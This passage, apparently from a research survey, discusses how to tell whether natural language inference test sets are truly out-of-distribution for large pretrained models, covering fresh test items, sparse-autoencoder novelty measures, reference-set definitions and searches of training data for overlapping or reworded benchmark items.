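The surest way to keep test items out of a model's pretraining data is to write new ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with Wikipedia sentences too recent for any of their models to have seen. They had two language models write the pairs, and kept 168 in MNLI's style and 148 written under instructions to avoid well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The eight models they tested scored between 93% and 98% on the 148 pairs.

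With the nouns removed, each of the eight models kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). No model could have memorized either group, so cues in the wording probably explain the difference. However, the groups also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and most pairs had only one human annotator.

New items rule out only the first kind of exposure, because a test set can be newer than all of a model's training data and still closely resemble part of it. The language models that wrote the MNLI-style hypotheses were given MNLI training pairs as examples, so the hypotheses would be similar in style to what a model trained on MNLI had already seen, no matter how recent the premises were.

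### Whether the term still applies

Some researchers doubt that "out-of-distribution" has a clear meaning for models trained on web-scale data. In *OODBench*, a study of models that handle both images and text, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) call the boundary "ill-defined". Such models have no closed list of categories, and their developers rarely release the training data. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) also find truly out-of-distribution datasets hard to define for models with so much pretraining. The best argument for this view is that nobody can compare a test set with a distribution they can't see, and that a corpus that large probably contains something like almost any test item.

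Keeping the training data secret limits what outsiders know about it, but the data is still a definite collection, and a test set either resembles it or does not. The strict definition of OOD also still applies, but it no longer separates one test set from another. Web text is mostly not labelled sentence pairs, so practically every NLI dataset is OOD relative to pretraining.

Suresh and colleagues propose measuring the shift inside the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal state with a small selection from a large dictionary of features. An input counts as more unusual if the description uses more features or fits poorly. They first tried this on a small GPT-2 model trained only on simple stories without typos, so that typos were certainly OOD. When every word contained a typo, the autoencoder used nearly 30% more features to describe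 the model's state.

The same reasoning is less secure for a large model. Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%. But web text is full of typos, so these inputs may have been harder to process without being new to the model. Also, the autoencoder for Llama was trained on one set of chat conversations, so "unusual" means unusual compared with that set.

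Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, agree that web-scale training has blurred the boundary, but they define OOD relative to an explicit reference set: the texts that an application is supposed to handle. If those texts are newsgroup posts, MNLI and RTE count as OOD, whether or not the underlying model was trained on them. In NLI research, the reference set would usually be the fine-tuning data.

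The main argument for naming the fine-tuning set is that the researcher controls it and anyone can inspect it, as with SNLI. If two copies of one model are fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI respectively and then tested on ANLI, they share the same earlier training, so the difference between their scores is due to the fine-tuning. The objection is that most papers report a single score, which mixes the effects of all the training stages. Even a fall in accuracy is ambiguous. When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on SNLI and it got worse at ANLI, the model may have learned little from SNLI that transfers, or it may have lost something it had learned about ANLI earlier. Naming the fine-tuning set still seems the best available option for a claim about fine-tuning, but it does not support a claim that the model had never seen such data.

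Some researchers measure how much test data overlaps with open training corpora. Lin and colleagues do this for their image benchmark and report negligible overlap with the training data of open models. The advantage of this approach is that it replaces a guess with a measurement, which the studies that GenBench labels "assumed shift" lack. The results can also be surprising. For example, ANLI's premises were more than three times as likely as MNLI's to be in OLMo 2's pretraining text.

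Searching training data for matching words gives different results depending on which part of an item is searched for. Most of the premises in ANLI's first round appear in OLMo 2's training data, but almost none of the longer hypotheses do. A more serious weakness is that these searches miss items with the same content in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, using embeddings and a language model as judge. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. In a separate experiment, they added reworded MuSR items to fine-tuning data at a rate of about four in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate, and accuracy on other MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points.

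Nobody has published a similar search for NLI, where the effect could be smaller or larger. Until someone does, finding no overlap is weak evidence that a test set is new to a model, though finding overlap is still informative. Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o-mini, and low overlap with an open corpus is evidence about these models only if their training data resembles that corpus.
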